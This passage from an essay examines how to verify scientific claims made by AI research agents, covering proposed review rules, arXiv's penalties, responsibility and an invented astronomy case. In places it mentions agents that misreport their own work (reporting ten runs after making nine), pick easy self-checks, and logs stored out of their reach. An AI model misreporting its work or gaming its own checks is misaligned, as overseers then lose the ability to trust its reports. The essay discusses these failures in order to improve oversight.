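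The drawback is that outsiders can't verify the findings or judge how serious they are. On 2 December the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while a statement it issued with two other agencies the same day described no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true, for instance if the danger is serious but years away. Nobody without access to the findings can tell. Bitcoin owners had the same difficulty, because bitcoin's signatures depend on a kind of mathematics called elliptic curves, and the joint statement did not reveal whether the weaknesses affect these curves.

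*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), published the day before the joint statement, favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argues that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger, and that nobody can assume a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that she does not think the recent findings show that current encryption is failing. She wants organisations to prepare faster and to build systems whose cryptography is easy to replace.

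The joint statement supports her point about secrecy. If two companies found such weaknesses separately within months, a third could find them too and might not tell anyone. Secrecy can therefore allow some time to replace the old cryptography, but probably not much.

Not every finding about cryptography needs this treatment. Shortly before the joint statement, Anthropic had openly announced an algorithm that could, in theory, solve some of the mathematical puzzles intended to resist quantum computers. The companies said the algorithm was unrelated to the weaknesses they were withholding. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Ben-Sasson (2026) sees no immediate threat in it but thinks it too important to dismiss. Because Anthropic published the papers, any cryptographer can look for errors in them.

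Outside experts could still partly check the secret findings. If an attack already works in practice, independent cryptographers could test it without learning the method, by encrypting a message and seeing whether the company can read it. If it works only in theory, a few of them would have to read the argument under a promise of confidentiality. Each company could also publish a digital fingerprint (a short code computed from the text) of its dated write-up. The code would reveal nothing useful to an attacker, but once the method is public, anyone could use the code to confirm that the company had not altered its account.

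## Rules proposed for AI research agents

The SETI Declaration does not mention AI agents, and governments have no rules that fill the gap. Mo points out that the European Union's AI Act covers the safety of AI systems in use, not whether their scientific results are right. Several groups of researchers have proposed rules for agents, and publishers have started to enforce a few of their own.

### Making agents attack their own claims

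Fa and Culjak, whose two agents drew opposite conclusions about vitamin D from one survey, start by contrasting science with programming, where an agent can run tests and each failure eliminates a wrong version. An agent that analyses stored data can always try another method, but each attempt adds a plausible explanation, and only a new measurement can eliminate the earlier ones.

They therefore want scientists to treat anything an agent concludes from existing data as a hypothesis until an experiment has tested it. Each claim should also come with the agent's best attempt to disprove it. The agent would propose other explanations and run the checks most likely to fail if the result came from biased selection, measurement error or an arbitrary choice of method. Journals would require a runnable copy of the analysis and encourage reviewers to use their own agents to check it.

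Fa and Culjak argue that researchers used to skip such checks because they took time that could go into the next paper. An agent can run them for almost nothing, so authors no longer have a good excuse for skipping them. This argument is convincing for reanalysis, and a reviewer's agent would quickly have found the missing half of the vitamin D result. But an agent that checks its own claim may repeat its own mistakes or choose tests that are easy to pass. The new experiment they propose is a stronger check than reanalysis, but it is more expensive. Fa and Culjak expect automated laboratories to run such experiments eventually.

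### Deciding which errors matter

*VERaiPHY* (Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2026) introduces a series of ten articles on using statistics to validate machine learning before physicists rely on it. The project is part of PHYSTAT, a programme of meetings on statistics in physics that began at CERN in 2000.

In *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, Grosso and colleagues argue that the checking a system needs depends on its job. Suppose a program should pick out 80 percent of a certain kind of particle spray but finds only 60 percent. The experiment will need more data, but its conclusions stay valid if the physicists know the true figure. They can also use a biased simulation if they correct it against independent data and allow for the remaining uncertainty. An anomaly detector can be allowed to be wrong often because its results are only suggestions. But physicists never accept an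 error that distorts the result and escapes the standard checks.

Another proposed rule is a form of blind analysis, in which an agent develops its method only on simulated data and the real data stay untouched until the final test. This can require a lot of computing. Fully simulating one particle collision takes 1 to 10 seconds, and a thorough analysis may need 1 to 10 billion simulated collisions, or about 30 to 3,000 years of processor time spread over many machines. People also have to check the agent's analysis, which can be as hard as writing it.

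The rule suits particle physics better than most fields, because few others can simulate their instruments so well. Researchers at Parkes would not have simulated a microwave oven, because nobody suspected one. Grosso and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in particle physics, where physicists cannot fully validate a method on the events they hope to discover because nobody has observed those events yet.

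### Keeping a record of every run

*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a two-year roadmap funded by the US Department of Energy, gives the most detailed proposal for automated laboratories. Under the roadmap, others should be able to reproduce the whole run, not just the result. Laboratories would record the run's plan, every use of a tool, the versions of the data and model, and each human approval. They would also measure how much their results vary between runs, since a language model may take different steps each time.

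Two of the roadmap's requirements address problems radio astronomers have encountered. Instruments that filter data as they arrive should record what they removed and why, which would have helped with the fast radio burst that a filter removed from the beam where it was strongest. Before an agent takes an action with serious consequences, someone should check its assumptions against measurements outside the agent's control. In general, an agent's freedom should match the cost, risk and reversibility of what it might do, and should grow only as evidence of its reliability accumulates.

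The roadmap sets a one-year target for building verification into every stage of an experiment. This seems optimistic given the previous roadmap's progress. After a year, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues classed none of its 14 original milestones as achieved. Six were partly achieved, seven were still open and they had redefined one. Most instruments still lack a standard control interface, and adding one to an existing machine takes a lot of work.

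### Contributors nobody can punish

In Mo's position paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, full records take the place of the reputation that an agent lacks, and three levels of review divide up the work:

- Software checks everything for consistency and basic statistical errors.
- People inspect a random sample, plus anything the software flags.
- People fully review claims for which the stakes are high.

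Work would also stop for human review at set points, such as when an agent moves from exploring to testing a hypothesis. Agents with a good record in a field would get lighter oversight.

Sampling can measure a problem without removing it. Mo imagines a biology laboratory whose agent suggests 10,000 compounds, 1 percent of which exploit artefacts in the data. If people inspect 300 at random, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad compound. On average they will find three and miss the other 97.

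Mo admits that the proposal would take up storage and researchers' time and reduce privacy, and that it might concentrate AI-assisted science in rich institutions. Subsidies and exemptions for exploratory work could reduce the harm. The exemptions need a limit, because an operator could call any search exploratory until it produced something exciting. They should probably end when somebody announces a finding.

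Two other proposals would make such records more useful. *Symposium* keeps a research community's history separate from the agents that work on it, so that a better agent can later reassess an older one's work. Ding and colleagues offer reviewers a checklist that links each disclosure to the failure it would expose. Of the systems they examined, only 38 percent had any reported method of checking that a finding was new.

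### Rules already in force

The clearest penalty comes from arXiv, the largest preprint server. Its code of conduct, quoted by Research Information, makes every author fully responsible for a paper's contents "irrespective of how the contents were generated". In 2026 arXiv specified a one-year ban for authors who clearly did not check a language model's output. Evidence that counts includes invented references, leftover chatbot comments and placeholder data (Tay). Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, argued that after finding such evidence "we can't trust anything in the paper" (FlowingData, 2026).

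The high threshold protects honest authors, but it catches only carelessness that is visible in the text, such as a model's note telling the author to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). If an agent makes nine training runs and reports ten, the text contains no such evidence.

According to *No. 028* (Torres, 2026), arXiv has also limited each person to two submissions a month since 1 October 2026. Rejected papers count towards the limit because moderators have already spent time on them (Wen, 2026). Boboris (2026) calls the cap a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. In September, arXiv had received 40,363 submissions, about twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support requests.

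The preprint server still received 42,000 new papers in October despite limiting each person to two a month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short a test, and the number might have been higher without the cap. But the cap doesn't limit how many people can submit, and it applies whether or not a paper is correct. One submitter would need 30 years to post OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, including those that Lean has checked.

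Journals rely more on disclosure. On 2 December, PLOS Medicine (2026) explained its publisher's updated rules on AI use and disclosure, and *Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance* announces a framework for authors, reviewers and editors. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite evidence that journals' disclosure rules have done little to reduce undisclosed AI writing, and they would rather have software record AI contributions automatically. According to Mo, no major journal required authors to submit their agents' logs.

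Nearly all journals and conferences also refuse to list an AI system as an author. Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) instead invited papers with AI systems as the primary authors, arguing that the ban encourages researchers to hide what AI did.

Funders face a related problem because AI can now write a polished application for anyone. Britain's Medical Research Council has brought back interviews for shortlisted applicants, according to Google DeepMind. Interviews may help the council choose whom to fund, but they don't check the results of the research.

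### Who answers for a false finding

Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that an agent cannot be an author because nobody can hold it morally responsible. Pennock also objects to calling agents "scientists". The people who use an agent must oversee it, disclose what it did and answer questions about the work. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* describes the danger of a "responsibility gap", in which an error does harm and no particular person is clearly responsible.

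Making whoever announces a finding responsible for it is the simplest way to close the gap, but that person may be unable to check some of what matters. For example, a biologist using a closed model can't inspect its training data for a leak, and blaming her for one wouldn't help anyone find it.

It seems fairer for each party to answer for what it controls. The company that made the model would answer for its statements about training data and logs, the observatory or laboratory for its instruments, and the agent's operator for the claim and the checks behind it. The operator would still have most of the responsibility, because an operator who can't get the necessary records can choose not to announce the discovery.

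### Applying SETI's duties to agents

The table below condenses Breakthrough Listen's ten-step checklist and the Declaration's rules on records and corrections into six duties, and divides the work between agents and people. The division, which no institution has adopted, is an inference from the cases at Cambridge, Parkes, Green Bank and Gran Sasso, and from the 2026 audits of agents' papers.

| Duty | What an agent can do alone | What needs people or equipment | Who answers for failure |
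|---|---|---|---|
| Check the instrument | Rerun the code on raw files and look for duplicates, gaps and wrong labels | Inspecting and remeasuring cables, clocks and receivers | The operator for code and files, the instrument's team for hardware |
| Test rival causes | List ordinary causes, predict the traces of each and look for them in stored data | Producing the artefact on purpose, and knowing what equipment is on the site | The operator |
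| Search for lookalikes | Search the whole archive, including signals that a filter rejected | Keeping the rejected data, and recognising local equipment | The operator for the search, the archive's managers for deletions |
| Confirm independently | Predict what a second team should see, and when | A second team and instrument with as few shared faults as possible | Each team for its own measurement |
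| Keep records | Log every run, prompt, version and discarded result | Writing down human decisions, and storing the log where the agent can't change it | The operator, and the model's developer for records only it holds |
| Correct in public | Watch for new evidence and draft a correction | Deciding to publish it and answering questions | Whoever announced the finding |

An agent can perform at least part of every duty, but most of the steps that settled the hardest cases are in the third column. The log needs protection because agents often misreport their own work.

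### One standard, or a stricter one for machines

The best argument for a single standard is that a finding is equally true whoever made it. Mo recalls that the chemist August Kekulé claimed to have discovered the structure of benzene in a dream. Chemists accepted the structure because the evidence supported it. A separate standard for machines would also require a reliable way to tell whether a person or a machine did the work. Deng Lüxiang, who runs the editorial office of a journal at Central South University in China, said in a talk that an editor had rejected his paper because the editor thought it read like AI, although he had typed every word himself (*邓履翔：合规使用生成式AI，核验与责任不能缺位*, Wang, 2026). And if AI-assisted papers faced harsher review, more authors would conceal the assistance.

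The strength of evidence depends on how it was obtained. A p-value of 0.001 is much weaker evidence from an agent that tested 10,000 hypotheses than from a person who tested one. Researchers also risk their careers if they invent results, which gives readers some reason to trust them that doesn't apply to agents.

A rule based on the search behind a finding, rather than on whether a person or an AI ran it, would address most of both arguments. Anyone reporting a finding would state how many things they tried and supply records to support the number. A person with one planned experiment could do this in a paragraph. An agent's operator or a person running a large automated search would need complete logs. A proof checked in Lean would need nothing extra, whoever wrote it.

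### Surprise, stakes or cost

Reviewers can't check every claim equally closely, so a rule has to specify which claims get more scrutiny. Bayes' rule gives a reason to prioritize surprising claims, because an unlikely claim needs stronger evidence. But people disagree about what is surprising, and a rule based only on surprise would miss errors in unsurprising claims. For example, the claim that the A-Lab had made a new compound was unremarkable for each of its 41 supposed discoveries.

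Mo would reserve full review for high-stakes findings, such as those about drugs, where a false claim can kill patients. A false claim about a distant star mostly wastes telescope time. But the stakes of early findings are often unknown, as with CRISPR's repeats in 1987.

Running the cheapest checks first catches the most errors per dollar. But an agent that follows only this rule will endlessly rerun the same code on the same data, which would never reveal a faulty detector.

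These three approaches can work together because they answer different questions. Cost is a good guide to which check to make first, surprise to how much evidence to demand before believing a claim, and stakes to how much to demand before acting on it. As a rough rule, a check is worth making if:

chance the claim is false × chance the check catches it × loss from accepting a false claim > cost of the check

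In the earlier example, 56 percent of the 18 findings that passed the strictest threshold were false. A check that catches 95 percent of false findings is therefore worth up to about half the loss it might prevent (0.56 × 0.95 = 0.53). If only 1 percent of the findings were false, the check would be worth at most about 1 percent of that loss. The actual limits are somewhat lower because the check will also reject some true findings.

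### Who pays for the tests

The strongest case for charging claimants for some of the testing is that someone who can produce 500 claims for the price of a lunch otherwise has little reason to stop at 50. At present, much of the burden falls on others, including arXiv's volunteer moderators.

The argument for testing claims with public money is that everyone benefits from a true discovery. If claimants had to pay for every test, a small university might have to abandon a good lead while a large company tested all of its own in laboratories it chose. Governments have started to invest in shared facilities. Google DeepMind reports that the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of them. The company also pays independent scientists to test hypotheses from its Co-Scientist agent. This is generous, but the company still decides who gets the money.

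The agent with 10,000 hypotheses shows where a rule might draw the line. Suppose each laboratory test costs $10,000. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the agent reports about 518 findings: 8 true ones, 500 flukes and 10 caused by faults. Testing them all costs about $650,000 per true finding. At the threshold corrected for 10,000 tests (0.000005), the flukes almost disappear, so the agent reports about 18 findings and the cost per true finding falls to $22,500. Moving to the stricter threshold without losing true findings takes about four times as much data, which may itself be expensive. But where the data already exist, the claimant can apply the stricter threshold with a little computing and save other people a lot of money on laboratory tests.

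It seems reasonable for claimants to pay for every check that needs only existing data and computing, and for public funders to help with the rest. Companies that release hundreds of results at once could contribute to a common fund, as long as they don't choose the testers.

### Whether strict rules would bury real anomalies

Scientists rejected quasicrystals for years, and a strict program might have deleted the "scruff" in Jocelyn Bell's telescope data, the first sign of pulsars, on the first day. Rules that require a full explanation before publication would hinder the strangest findings most, because nobody can explain them yet.

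The opposing argument is that loose rules also cause anomalies to be overlooked. A real discovery is easy to miss among 42,000 papers a month, and scientists who have chased several false alarms may ignore the next one.

Much of this conflict disappears if operators must meet the strict rules to call something a "discovery" but not to publish the data. An operator could publish a signal as an open candidate, without claiming to know what it is, along with the records and a list of remaining checks. The 2026 Declaration already allows this for SETI. This requires storage, and somebody has to review the open candidates from time to time. An agent could do that well, since it can compare each new observation with thousands of old candidates.

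### An invented case

Suppose an astronomer has an agent search 50,000 archived recordings from one telescope for repeating signals. The agent tries 20,000 possible periods in each recording, which makes a billion tests. In 11 recordings of the same patch of sky, it finds pulses about every 1,311 seconds, or 22 minutes. The strongest detection has a local p-value of one in ten trillion. Multiplying by the number of tests gives a global p-value of one in 10,000, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The agent saves its code, the raw data and the number of tests, and drafts a report with the word "beacon" in the title.

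The agent repeats the analysis on unfiltered data, using new code. Two of the 11 recordings turn out to be copies of others under different file names, leaving nine recordings spread over six years. The astronomer asks the observatory's engineer to confirm that the receiver and clock were working properly on those dates.

**Rival causes.** Pulses from a device on the ground would keep time with a clock on the ground, while pulses from a distant star would arrive up to about eight minutes early or late, depending on where the Earth was in its orbit. The original search looked only at timing within each recording, so the timing between recordings is unused evidence. The agent works out the exact period from six recordings and predicts when pulses should appear in the other three. All three predictions are right to within five seconds when the agent corrects for the Earth's orbit, and wrong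 by minutes when it doesn't. The corrected predictions would be this accurate by luck about once in two million attempts.

**Lookalikes.** A search of the whole archive finds 40 signals from all over the sky that repeat every 1,200 seconds. The agent can't identify them, but the engineer recognizes that they come from a calibration device that the manual doesn't mention. Their timing is synchronized to clocks on the ground, so they don't explain the candidate.

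**Confirmation.** The astronomer privately asks a team at an observatory in another country to look for the signal. The team observes for two hours and sees nothing. This proves little, because the signal appears in only nine (15 percent) of the archive's 60 separate recordings of that patch of sky. The agent calculates that the team needs 19 two-hour sessions for a 95 percent chance of detecting it. A committee of astronomers approves the 38 hours of telescope time, and in the eighth session the team detects the pulses at the time the agent predicted.

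If all 19 sessions had failed, the timing evidence would still have been good. The astronomer would have published the signal as an unconfirmed candidate, along with the data, so that someone could re-examine it later.

**Novelty.** The agent finds no earlier report of the source. The astronomer also writes to specialists, and one of them has an unpublished note of a single pulse from the same position. The specialist sends its date and becomes a co-author.

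The astronomer deletes "beacon" from the paper's title because a slowly spinning star could produce regular pulses, as the first pulsar did, and nothing in the data favours a transmitter. The paper announces a periodic radio source of unknown nature. It states that an agent found the source and reports the billion tests, the two duplicate files and the seven sessions that found nothing. The astronomer signs the paper and answers questions about it.

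A month later, a reader notices that the agent's code overstated the brightness of the pulses by a factor of two. The astronomer confirms the error and publishes a correction the same week. The period and position do not change.
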